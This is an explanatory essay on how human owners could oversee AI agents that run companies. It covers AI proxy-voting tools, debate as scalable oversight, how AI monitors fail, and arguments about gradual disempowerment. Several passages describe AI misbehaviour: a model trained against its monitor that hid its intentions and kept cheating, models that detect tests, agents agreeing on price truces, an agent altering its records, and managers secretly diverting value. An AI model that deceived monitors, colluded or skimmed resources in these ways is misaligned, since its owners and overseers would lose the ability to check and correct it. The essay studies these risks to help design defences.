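Callahan replied to such worries by distinguishing a technical sandbox, which confines software, from a regulatory one, a set of legal rules. He compared them to a firewall and a fire code, and said that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is sound, but while fire inspectors can see a burnt wall for themselves, Delaware's officials would inspect records that the agent might have altered.

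Some evidence would lie outside the agent's control. A bank could confirm the cash directly. The AIC would deal only with organisations, which would have their own copies of each contract and could complain to the Secretary of State. The ferry company could compare a sample of suppliers' invoices with the agent's signed records and find purchases that the agent had left out or misreported. It could do this without understanding how the agent works. It would not discover deals with suppliers it had never heard of unless it also compared the records with the bank's list of payments.

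The June draft does not require any of these comparisons, an outside auditor, or a log that the agent cannot edit. The Secretary of State may audit the member's records on request. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, said in October that a lawyer would review the agent's logs, and Fasken describes software limits that the agent would have to check before acting. The June text includes neither safeguard, though the committee would have the power to add rules.

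## AI tools that read, vote and check for owners

An agent's records protect owners only if someone reads them. Reading them is slow, as is studying the filings of several thousand companies before their annual meetings, but software can now do much of this work cheaply. Some large investors already use language models to prepare their votes, and AI researchers are studying how a weak judge might supervise a more capable system. If the tools are good enough, owners could use them to oversee companies they do not understand.

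### JPMorgan drops its voting advisers

*(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) traces investment managers' reliance on advisory firms to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor told pension managers that voting shares was part of their duty to savers. The SEC took up the idea in 2003, and managers came to believe that they had to vote on everything. Few could study every proposal, so they bought recommendations. By some estimates, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis have roughly 90% of this market, according to Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that regulates investment managers, conceded that the SEC's own guidance may have led managers to treat the advice as legal protection.

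J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the fund business of JPMorgan Chase, has replaced proxy advisers in the United States with its own software. According to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), it first stopped showing staff the advisers' recommendations, then began building a system that uses AI to assess filings, collect data and summarise research for more than 3,000 American annual meetings. Since 1 April 2026 it has used no adviser's research on American companies, except where a conflict of interest or a regulation obliges it to hand over the decision. In *Letter to Shareholders*, Erdoes (2026) claims that no other major asset manager had done this before. Wells Fargo has also left Institutional Shareholder Services, for a platform that uses technology from Broadridge, a financial software company.

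People still decide how the firm votes. Its stewardship staff work with its investment professionals, and in 2025 its funds split their votes on 2,198 proposals, which suggests that fund managers sometimes disagreed. But the stewardship team has 31 people, and the firm voted on 100,672 proposals that year, about thirteen per team member every working day. The software's summary may therefore be most of what anyone reads for routine votes.

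The firm had to do more than read to decide how to vote on a pay plan that could give the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla shares worth as much as $1 trillion. A language model could extract the 12 sets of milestones from the filing and calculate, as the firm did, that the first target for Tesla's market value required growth of only 7% a year over ten years. The firm also met Tesla four times and raised its concerns with most of the directors, then voted for the plan. It judges such plans partly by the risk that the chief executive will leave, and it could not learn the size of that risk from Tesla's filings.

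J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes the platform as assessing filings and summarising research. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, by lawyers at Wachtell Lipton (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report that the platform would give recommendations to fund managers. A recommendation has more influence over a vote than a summary does. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a fund manager who accepts thirteen recommendations a day without opening a filing has formal authority over the votes, while the software has real authority.

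Daly sees promise in an AI agent that could review hundreds of companies' voting documents and recommend votes "pretty much, for free", as ESG Dive quotes him. He wants managers to be able to audit the agent's work and oversee its output. He also said that AI able to carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

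The switch has not visibly disrupted voting so far. According to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026), American companies' pay plans still get much less support when an adviser opposes them. Across the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, the gap in support shrank gradually from 27.7 percentage points in 2021 to 19.8 in 2026.

Norway's $2.1 trillion state investment fund uses language models to screen every company it invests in, according to Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*. TradeArabia's *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches* reports that the fund uses Anthropic's Claude to scan more than 7,000 companies for links to problems such as forced labour and corruption. The fund says this uncovers concerns that data vendors and the international press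 often miss, especially in emerging markets. That is plausible, since a local newspaper may report a factory inspection that no analyst in Oslo would have time to find.

### Testing models on company filings

Summarising is the task closest to what JPMorgan's tool does. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had ChatGPT summarise companies' reports. The summaries were much shorter and explained the share price's reaction better. They also exaggerated the reports' tone, making cheerful ones more cheerful, so an owner who read only summaries might think a company's decent year was an excellent one.

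Early models were poor at answering specific questions. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 150 questions about public companies, and GPT-4 Turbo with a document search tool answered 19% correctly. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) set 537 harder questions, written by experts, and let models search the SEC's database. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right at an average cost of $3.79 a question. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the accuracy figure is out of date, but the cost is still informative. At that price, asking twenty questions about each of the 12,296 companies where BlackRock votes would cost about $930,000, roughly as much as three staff at $300,000 each.

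AI models find it harder to detect errors than to answer questions. *FinAuditing* (2025) tested 13 models on whether the labels, relationships and totals in companies' structured filings were consistent. Accuracy dropped by as much as 60% to 90% when models had to reason across several linked documents. Understanding Enron's notes and GE's three columns required the same kind of reasoning.

Old cases are a poor test of these tools, because the model may know how they ended. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) showed in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could recall exact economic figures from before their training data ended. Telling a model to ignore later events did not solve the problem, and models were good at working out which company a disguised document described. A model that objects to the Raptors in Enron's 2000 accounts may be repeating the Powers report. A fair test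 needs filings published after the model's training, and the tester must then wait for the outcome, which could take decades for GE's nursing-home insurance policies.

Better reading ability also solves only part of the problem. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?*, the law professor Erik Gerding distinguishes three kinds of complexity. Contracts may have intricate terms, a security may take its value from layers of other assets, and its risk may depend on events elsewhere in the market. A model that reads quickly can handle intricate terms, but it can't value assets that a company has not described, and it could not have learned from the contracts alone how other traders would respond to JPMorgan's huge position. In 2017, before the current tools existed, Gerding thought investors would gain more from plain statements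 of why a deal existed and how the intermediaries were paid.

Companies will also adapt to AI tools that read their filings. Mondaq advises them to consider how AI models could read their explanations. That may only mean writing clearly, but it could also mean avoiding words that software treats as negative. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads. After researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, these companies used fewer of them, so even an accurate count of those words became a less reliable sign of bad news.

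### Two models argue before a weaker judge

Reading tools help when an owner could understand the material given enough time. Scalable oversight methods are meant for the harder case, in which the judge is less capable than the system it supervises. In one proposed method, called debate, two capable models argue opposite sides of a question and attack each other's claims, and a weaker judge picks the winner.

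In the ferry company's case, one AI model might argue that the hourly fares will keep profits high, and the other that they are driving the islanders away. The shareholder cannot assess the fare model, but the dispute may narrow to whether islanders made fewer bookings in March than a year earlier, which he can check. Debate works if the side telling the truth can usually steer the argument to a point the judge can settle.

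Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, each arguing for a digit. This showed that competition could produce useful evidence, though a digit is far simpler than a company.

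Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates between language models that had read a story, judged by models and people who had not. After a debate, model judges answered 76% of questions about the story correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider set of tasks. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. Shareholders are often in the first situation, because managers have records that shareholders never see. Debate is less promising when shareholders have all the records and still cannot understand them.

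Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* borrows the Elo rating from chess, where the chance that a player beats an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

and d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to fool it, and measured how a model's rating in four such contests rose with its general ability. They then considered a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate. In the other contests the rates were 13.5% for Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for finding a flaw that an opponent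 had hidden in computer code, and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fell further as the system grew stronger.

A 51.7% success rate is better than it sounds if the owner can check repeatedly. If the results were independent, a manager would get through ten checks about once in 1,400 tries. At the 10% rate for hidden code, it would get through about 35% of the time. But the checks are unlikely to be independent, because an argument that fools the overseer once will probably fool it again.

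A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw in a long chain of steps. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents debate rules for this situation and proves that under them an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in each step's probability. GE's insurance reserves come close to breaking that assumption, because a small change in one estimate compounds over decades.

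Debate between AI models also depends on genuine evidence. If two models had debated Enron's Avici hedge using only the contracts, both would have quoted the same false date.

### Trusting the monitor

Owners who use an AI tool to monitor a manager they can't judge have to judge the tool instead. If it is capable enough to follow the business, they probably can't follow the tool either. Owners already have this problem with auditors. Arthur Andersen understood the Raptors, the off-balance-sheet vehicles Enron used to hide losses, but did not protect Enron's shareholders. Unlike an AI tool, though, an auditor has a licence and clients to lose.

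A monitor may not need to be as capable as the manager it checks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), GPT-4o read the private reasoning of a more capable OpenAI model as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o was good at catching attempts to cheat, and did much better when it saw the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the stronger model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Owners can therefore use a monitor to catch a cheating agent, but training the agent against that monitor may make the monitor unreliable.

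Owners could test a monitor with planted cases without knowing how it works. The ferry shareholders might slip 100 false invoices among the real ones and see how many it finds. If it finds them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such invoices, because a monitor that missed 3% would catch all 100 less than 5% of the time. Someone must still invent the false invoices, and passing the test is little evidence that the monitor would notice other kinds of fault, such as a hedge turning into a bet.

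The monitor may also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 records of language models at work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A monitor that works harder when it suspects a test would do better in tests than in real use. Real past frauds would make more convincing test cases, but they may have been in the monitor's training data.

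Another option is to reward the monitor for each error it finds, much as short selling rewarded Chanos for finding problems at Enron, but false alarms are a problem. Suppose 35 of the 7,000 companies that Norway's fund scans are hiding serious trouble, and the software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag about 32 companies correctly and 348 incorrectly, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. Rewarding every alarm would produce more false ones. Rewarding only confirmed errors is better, but confirming them can take as much expert work as GE's insurance review did.

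### When the monitor and the manager fail together

Buying the AI that monitors a company from a different maker than the AI that manages it seems a sensible precaution. In Anthropic's office shop, the AI chief executive and shopkeeper ran on the same model, and both were ready to sign an illegal onion contract. A rival's model might have flagged the problem, and it would have less reason to protect the company that made the AI manager.

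Models from different makers still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four choices per question, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. So the models an owner would most want as monitors may be the least independent.

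One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same public text. If most writing about ferry fares assumes that islanders will pay whatever they must, the pricing agent and the model checking it may both assume so. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

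Shared mistakes limit what extra monitors can achieve. Let c be the chance that a fault falls in a blind spot common to all of them, and r the chance that any one of them misses it otherwise. Then k monitors all miss the fault with probability

c + (1 − c)·rᵏ.

If each monitor misses 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, three monitors together miss only 0.8%. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, that blind spot hides 10% of faults. Three monitors together then miss about 10.1%, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

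Sharing an AI supplier with a company creates other risks for an investor. Norway's fund screens companies with Claude, the model behind the shopkeeper Luna. If a listed company handed its purchasing to the same model, one faulty update could affect both the purchasing and the fund's screening at once. The supplier would also earn money from both, as Andersen did from auditing and consulting for Enron.

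The same thing could happen inside a company. Directors now use generative AI to get through their board papers and draft challenging questions for meetings, according to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the ferry manager wrote her passenger forecast with the same model, the directors could fail to ask about whatever she had missed, and the meeting would still seem rigorous.

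The same mistake could also occur across the market. If most asset managers build their own voting tools on a few companies' models, the tools may look independent and still misread the same sentence in the same filing. Proxy advisers could also be wrong at thousands of companies at once, but everyone knew they were the common source.

Models from different companies will not necessarily oppose one another. In Andon Labs' simulated vending contest, agents built on three companies' models agreed to price truces. A monitor that can exchange messages with the manager might make a deal with it, so owners have reason to stop the two from communicating.

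Evidence from outside the models is less likely to share their faults. A person's count of passengers on the quay does not depend on the text the fare model learned from, nor does a bank's statement of the ferry company's balance depend on how either model reads the accounts.

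## If no human could follow how companies work: the argument over human owners

Shareholders can check that a ferry company has customers by counting its passengers, but to judge its strategy they usually need someone who understands the business. Suppose people still owned all the shares, but AI agents chose what a company sold, bargained with other companies' agents and rewrote its contracts every hour, and no human could follow an explanation of why this worked. Writers on AI disagree about whether the shares would give their owners any control, or even a reliable income.

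In a blog essay, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human owners would lose control of their companies long before they lost legal title. He was responding to people who expect humans to live comfortably as owners once machines do most of the work.

### Aristocrats in an industrial economy

Millidge compared these future owners with the European aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, which was then most of the capital, and dominated politics. They were also rich enough to make the huge investments that factories, canals and railways needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures in the economy, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

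He thinks landowners lost their position partly because capital changed its form. They understood farms and could set rents that took most of what a tenant produced. But they did not know what a factory would earn on the same land, and they competed with each other for tenants, so industrialists paid an ordinary rent and kept the rest. Many industrialists also needed little outside money after their first loan, because the profits of one mill could pay for the next.

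Economists find the aristocrats' decline puzzling too. According to *Social class and the spirit of capitalism*, standard theories of wealth inequality cannot explain why the wealthiest and best-educated people neither led British industrialisation nor gained most from it. But industrialisation did not ruin the rich in general, and some owners of capital gained much more than others. LSE's *Industrialization, Returns, Inequality in 19th Century Prussia* (2024) describes research by Thilo Albers, Felix Kersting and Timo Stieglitz, who found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a place's industrial employment raised the richest 1%'s share of its wealth by more than seven percentage points.

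Some readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that families who lost everything are easy to overlook. Millidge thinks many aristocrats' descendants live no worse than they would have without industrialisation, so his claim is more about their power than their comfort.

Millidge doubts that modern investors can own a slice of everything and so avoid the aristocrats' mistake. An S&P 500 fund holds today's large companies, but in a technological upheaval most of the growth goes to new ones, and ordinary savers can hardly buy into those while they are small. If AI-run firms grew this way, a passive owner would buy in late, at a price that already reflected their growth.

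Millidge adds that if newcomers capture any part of each round of growth, the original owners' share of the economy must keep shrinking, and it shrinks faster the more they capture. Suppose the original owners begin with the whole economy, which doubles each round. If newcomers take 1% of the gain on the owners' capital, the owners still have about 95% of the economy after ten doublings. If newcomers take half of the gain, which is closer to Millidge's estimate for past and present economies, the owners end with less than 6%. But the economy is then 1,024 times its original size, so the owners' capital has grown almost 58-fold.

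The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people. Humans as a whole would lose their share only if the gains went to AI systems, and some of Millidge's critics expect the law to keep denying property rights to software. But ownership can lapse. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026), a law professor, imagines a newsletter that software writes, sends and bills for. If the record of its owner disappeared, the software would keep collecting subscriptions and paying its suppliers. Fagan would usually give such a business to the first person who gained access to the software and took custody of it. If nobody found this worthwhile, he would have governments or charities offer bounties.

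### Owners on paper

In his fifth point, the one most relevant to oversight, Millidge argues that investors already have little control over the companies they own. They have little reason to study each company and cannot see the personal relationships and internal structure it depends on. In practice, he writes, ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses.

AI managers would widen the gap. They could take in more information than any investor, decide faster, probably reason better, and coordinate closely with one another. Much of their business would be in new industries that humans had never understood. Shareholders would still hold meetings and the share register would list human names, but the AI managers would make the real decisions. Millidge offers no measurements to support this, though Dimon's late discovery of JPMorgan's trading positions is consistent with it.

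In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that owners who refused to hand over so much control would lose out to competitors. A company that made its AI agents wait for human approval would act more slowly than its rivals and might eventually fail. If a supervised ferry company returned 5% a year and an unsupervised one 8%, most investors would probably buy the second. Close oversight might not work anyway, because AI systems would operate too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to follow.

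Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy serves people partly because it needs them. Pay for work accounts for about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending for about 70%. Companies' need for staff has helped owners too. Watkins warned Enron's chairman, GE's internal auditors questioned the rollforward, and baristas in Stockholm put an AI manager's strangest purchases on display. A company without human staff would have no employees to draw attention to such problems.

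The law might not slow the change much. Fagan imagines a company that prepares tax returns with software that updates itself by reading the tax code. Today the directors might need to have human specialists check the updates. Once the software is clearly better than the specialists, Fagan thinks directors could fulfil their duties by making sure it stays better, perhaps just by confirming that someone has installed the latest version. Accountants, similarly, are not expected to check a pocket calculator by hand. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, so people would remain on the board, but Fagan expects their role to resemble that of trustees guarding property.

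He concedes that no company has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because nobody can compute every change in advance. He expects software to overcome this, but his test has a weakness for owners because it measures the software's ability and not its loyalty. If software earned 20% more than a human manager and kept 5% of its earnings for its own purposes, the owners would still receive 14% more than before. Directors would be right to keep the software, but they might never learn that it was taking anything.

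### If the managers want what the owners want

One reader replied under Millidge's essay that the information gap does little harm if people can build AI systems that reliably pursue their owners' interests, which AI researchers call alignment, and still compete with other systems. The reader imagined aristocrats entering the Industrial Revolution with a given share of the capital and the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would not have needed to understand steel mills, and would probably have kept most of their share.

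The managers would not need to be perfectly loyal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the ferry board that learned the facts one time in five expected to gain £53,600 with its human manager. A board that never learned the facts would expect to gain more than that with an AI manager that found a good project 95% of the time, as long as the AI's favourite project delivered more than about 56% of the board's possible £100,000 gain (α above about 0.56).

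The calculation assumes that the manager's favourite project never harms the owners, and that they have some idea of α. Buffett's shareholders could judge his α from his enormous stake in Berkshire. Owners would have no such evidence about an AI manager. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that an AI agent's objectives emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes this process. Owners would therefore depend on tests done before they appointed the manager, and on whoever ran them.

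Loyalty would also have to survive each upgrade. Suppose a loyal manager reports that it can build a more profitable successor, with a 90% chance that the successor will be loyal too. Owners under pressure from rivals might accept. After seven such upgrades, the chance that every successor had been loyal would be about 48%. A loyal manager would help its owners check the next one, so the odds might improve with each upgrade. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* expect something like this, and think careful owners would give up profit for safety mainly once, by accepting a delay at the start. Its defenders expect owners to face the choice between safety and profit repeatedly.

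### Returns from companies that owners cannot explain

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors admitted to having "very little sense of what my current stocks are doing" and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. A critic agreed but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that companies' actions do not differ greatly from shareholders' interests and that people who understand little about companies still do well by buying their shares. The critic said AI-run firms could likewise return most of their surplus to shareholders, who could spend it on whatever they liked, such as art, and asked for a plausible story in which the shareholders lost their purchasing power.

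Passive owners are strong evidence for the critic, because a person who has held an index fund for decades has earned money from thousands of companies without understanding their strategies. But other people did understand parts of those companies, and the share prices reflected their work. The index fund's record therefore shows that an individual owner can do without understanding, but not how owners would fare if no human understood the companies and AI systems had to do the analysis instead.

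Economists have studied owners who know less than the people they employ. One side in the debate over AI points out that in models with an imperfectly rational owner and a perfectly rational employee, the employee does not take hugely more than in other models. The other side replies that these models usually assume laws and institutions strong enough to enforce the contract, and that very capable AI agents might weaken those institutions.

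The critic also distinguishes income from control. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer while AI systems make a growing share of the economy's decisions and use a growing share of its resources. Someone with £10,000 in an index fund has almost no control over companies today, so losing that control would hardly change their life. Owners as a group would lose more, because they could no longer correct companies that stopped paying them.

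### How long a steady loss stays hidden

Suppose an AI manager quietly diverts 1% of a company's value every year to its own purposes, such as computing power the business does not need. An owner who would otherwise have earned 7% a year earns 6%. Over 40 years, £10,000 grows to about £103,000 instead of £150,000. The owner loses almost a third of the final sum, but would struggle to notice the diversion in any one year, because a single company's return may easily differ from the market's by 20 percentage points.

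Luck affects the average return less as the years add up. If the return relative to the market typically varies by s a year, the standard error, or typical error, of an average over n years is s/√n. An average shortfall of m therefore reaches two standard errors, the point at which an owner can begin to rule out luck, after (2s/m)² years, the same formula that applied to Buffett's record. With s at 20% and m at 1%, that is 4 × 0.2² / 0.01², or 1,600 years. If a manager took 5% a year, the shortfall would reach the threshold after 64 years, which is longer than most people hold a share.

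Even these figures are optimistic. After 1,600 years the owner would have only about an even chance of seeing a shortfall that large, since luck helps the manager as often as it hurts. An 80% chance would take about 3,200 years. Checking the share price every day would not improve the estimate of the average, because a day's loss is tiny compared with a day's ordinary movement.

A closer comparison helps much more. If the ferry company's shareholders compared it with a rival line across the same bay, and the gap between the two typically varied by only 5 points a year, they would need 100 years to detect a 1% diversion.

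An index fund can also pool results across its companies. If luck affects each company independently, one year of results from 500 companies is as informative as 500 years from one. The fund would then need only about three years to detect a 1% diversion at all of them. The fund would not learn which companies were worst, but it could support a general rule, such as requiring all of them to pay out more cash.

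The companies' luck might be correlated, especially if the same few AI models managed them. If the correlation between any two companies' results were just 0.01, the fund would need about 19 years, and adding more companies could never reduce that below 16.

### An owner of everything has nothing to compare

Pooling works only if the fund can compare its 500 companies with an honest benchmark, and someone who owns the whole market has none. Weighted by size, the gaps between each company's return and the market average always cancel out, however much the managers are taking. If companies would return 7% under honest managers and every manager diverts one percentage point, the market returns 6% and each company looks normal beside the rest.

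Past returns would be a poor benchmark for the owner, because the market's return also varies, by perhaps 16 percentage points a year. Even an owner who knew that honest managers would earn 7% on average would need about 1,000 years of returns to distinguish that from 6%. Nobody would know what honest managers would earn, either, because AI managers might make companies far more productive. If they could earn 12% for the owners but passed on 9%, owners whose parents earned 7% would be delighted, even though the managers had kept a quarter of the possible return.

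Owners could preserve a benchmark by leaving some companies under human managers. This would apply Fagan's test to the whole economy, but it would set only a minimum return. If human managers earned 7%, AI managers could pass on 8% and keep everything above that. Human-run companies might also fail before producing enough results to compare.

National statistics offer a rougher check. If an economy grew quickly while households' share of its output kept falling, the rest might be going to investment that would later benefit people. Or it might reflect the pattern that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which most economic activity serves the AI systems themselves. Someone would have to understand the investment to tell which was happening.

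### Cash, limits and dismissal

Dividends are the easiest result to check, because an owner who understands nothing about a company can see whether they have arrived. But when the business doesn't earn enough to cover them, a manager can keep them up for years by borrowing or selling assets, and owners who can't follow the accounts may find out only when the payments stop.

Owners must also know how much cash to expect. They could demand a fixed sum every year and dismiss the manager if it paid less, so they would not have to measure profit. But if the ferry company owed them £1 million a year and could pay £3 million, the manager would control the other £2 million. Owners could set the sum by asking rival AI managers to bid for the job and choosing the one that offered the largest yearly payment, as long as the bidders did not agree to bid low.

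Dividends must also keep their buying power. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Dividends could then rise every year while buying less food and housing.

Owners can limit what a company does without judging its results. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can act only by using a secure digital certificate, and anything done without the certificate has no legal force. The chief AI manager can give other agents narrow permissions. An owner could put £1 million into an A-corp to keep its agents away from the rest of her money. She could then lose little more than that if the law also protected her from the company's debts. A bank's computer could refuse a payment that lacked a valid certificate, even if no one understood the purchase.

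A limit depends on its author recognising the danger in advance. A rule against buying ships would not stop a manager from renting ships on terms that amounted to buying them, and agents might invent a new kind of contract that no rule covered. Someone must also set the same limits for competitors, or the company that accepts them may lose business. Applying capital minimums like those in Delaware's draft law requires somebody to value the company's assets and debts.

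Owners who rely on dismissing the manager must be able to tell when to do it. Suppose they dismiss any manager whose company falls 20 points behind the market in a year. If returns relative to the market follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, this rule would dismiss about 15.9% of honest managers each year and 17.1% of those that diverted 1%. A manager that diverted 5% would lose its job in fewer than one year in four. The threat of dismissal would do little to deter a manager that understood these odds.

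Owners would also need a better manager to replace the old one. A new manager built on the same model might behave exactly like its predecessor. If only the old manager could read the company's contracts and plans, replacing it might lose the company its customers and suppliers. Owners could make the threat of replacement more believable by requiring that a second AI system be able to run the business at any time, but they would still have to trust the two systems not to cooperate against them.

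### Rivals, prices and courts

Competition removes badly run companies even when owners can't identify them. Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen to A-corps that let untrustworthy agents control their assets, because these companies would waste money and computing power and eventually fail. They expect each surviving company to pursue a consistent set of goals.

An A-corp's goals need not include paying shareholders. Arbel and colleagues expect these goals to match those of its senior AI managers, who would have a strong reason to conserve the company's resources. Suppose two companies each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays out 4% and grows by 6% a year, while the other keeps all its earnings and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the second company is more than twice as large as the first. Customers might prefer it for its lower prices, and competition would favor managers that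 pay shareholders nothing.

Investors can prevent this while companies need their money. A manager that never pays investors will struggle to sell new shares, so competition for capital favours managers that do pay. But Millidge points out that successful firms in new industries often finance their growth from their own profits, as many early industrialists did.

Share prices could give human owners the benefit of AI traders' understanding. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices become more informative as study becomes cheaper. Consider a version of their worked example where the predictable and unpredictable parts of a share's return vary equally. If the cost of study leaves about 10.5% of the price's movement unrelated to the facts that traders can learn, AI that made study ten times cheaper would reduce that to about 1%. Human shareholders would not need to follow the business, because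 the share price would fall if a manager took too much.

This assumes that traders profit by exposing managers. AI traders might instead cooperate with them, as rival agents did when they agreed on prices in Andon Labs' simulations. Investors could also detect a diversion from the share price only by comparing it with what the share would otherwise be worth. Suppose a share could pay £7 a year forever and investors want a 7% return, so the share is worth £100. If traders discover that the manager will always keep £1 of the £7, the price falls to about £86. Anyone who buys after that earns the usual 7%, so later returns no longer show a loss. If the managers of every company had done this from the start, all shares would be priced too low, and no human would have seen the higher prices.

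Courts could order a manager to return what it took if an owner could prove the case. Judges who could not follow the business would have to rely on other AI systems to explain it, perhaps through debates between models. Fagan's account of directors' duties would also make such cases harder to win. If directors may rely in good faith on software that outperforms people, shareholders could not easily blame them for the resulting losses.

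Arbel and colleagues think courts could influence the AI managers directly. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it would try not to lose them in a lawsuit, even though prison could not deter it. This works best when the victim is an outsider, such as a customer the company has cheated. When the victims are the company's own shareholders, fining the company takes more of their money. The court would instead need to recover whatever the manager had moved out of the company, and to know which of many agents and copies now controlled it.

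Courts also need a government willing to enforce ownership. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, because it would no longer depend on their work. Their critics reply that rich shareholders would use their votes and money to protect their power. That would help founders and large investors more than people with small savings in an index fund, whose managers would be tempted to leave the political fight to other funds.
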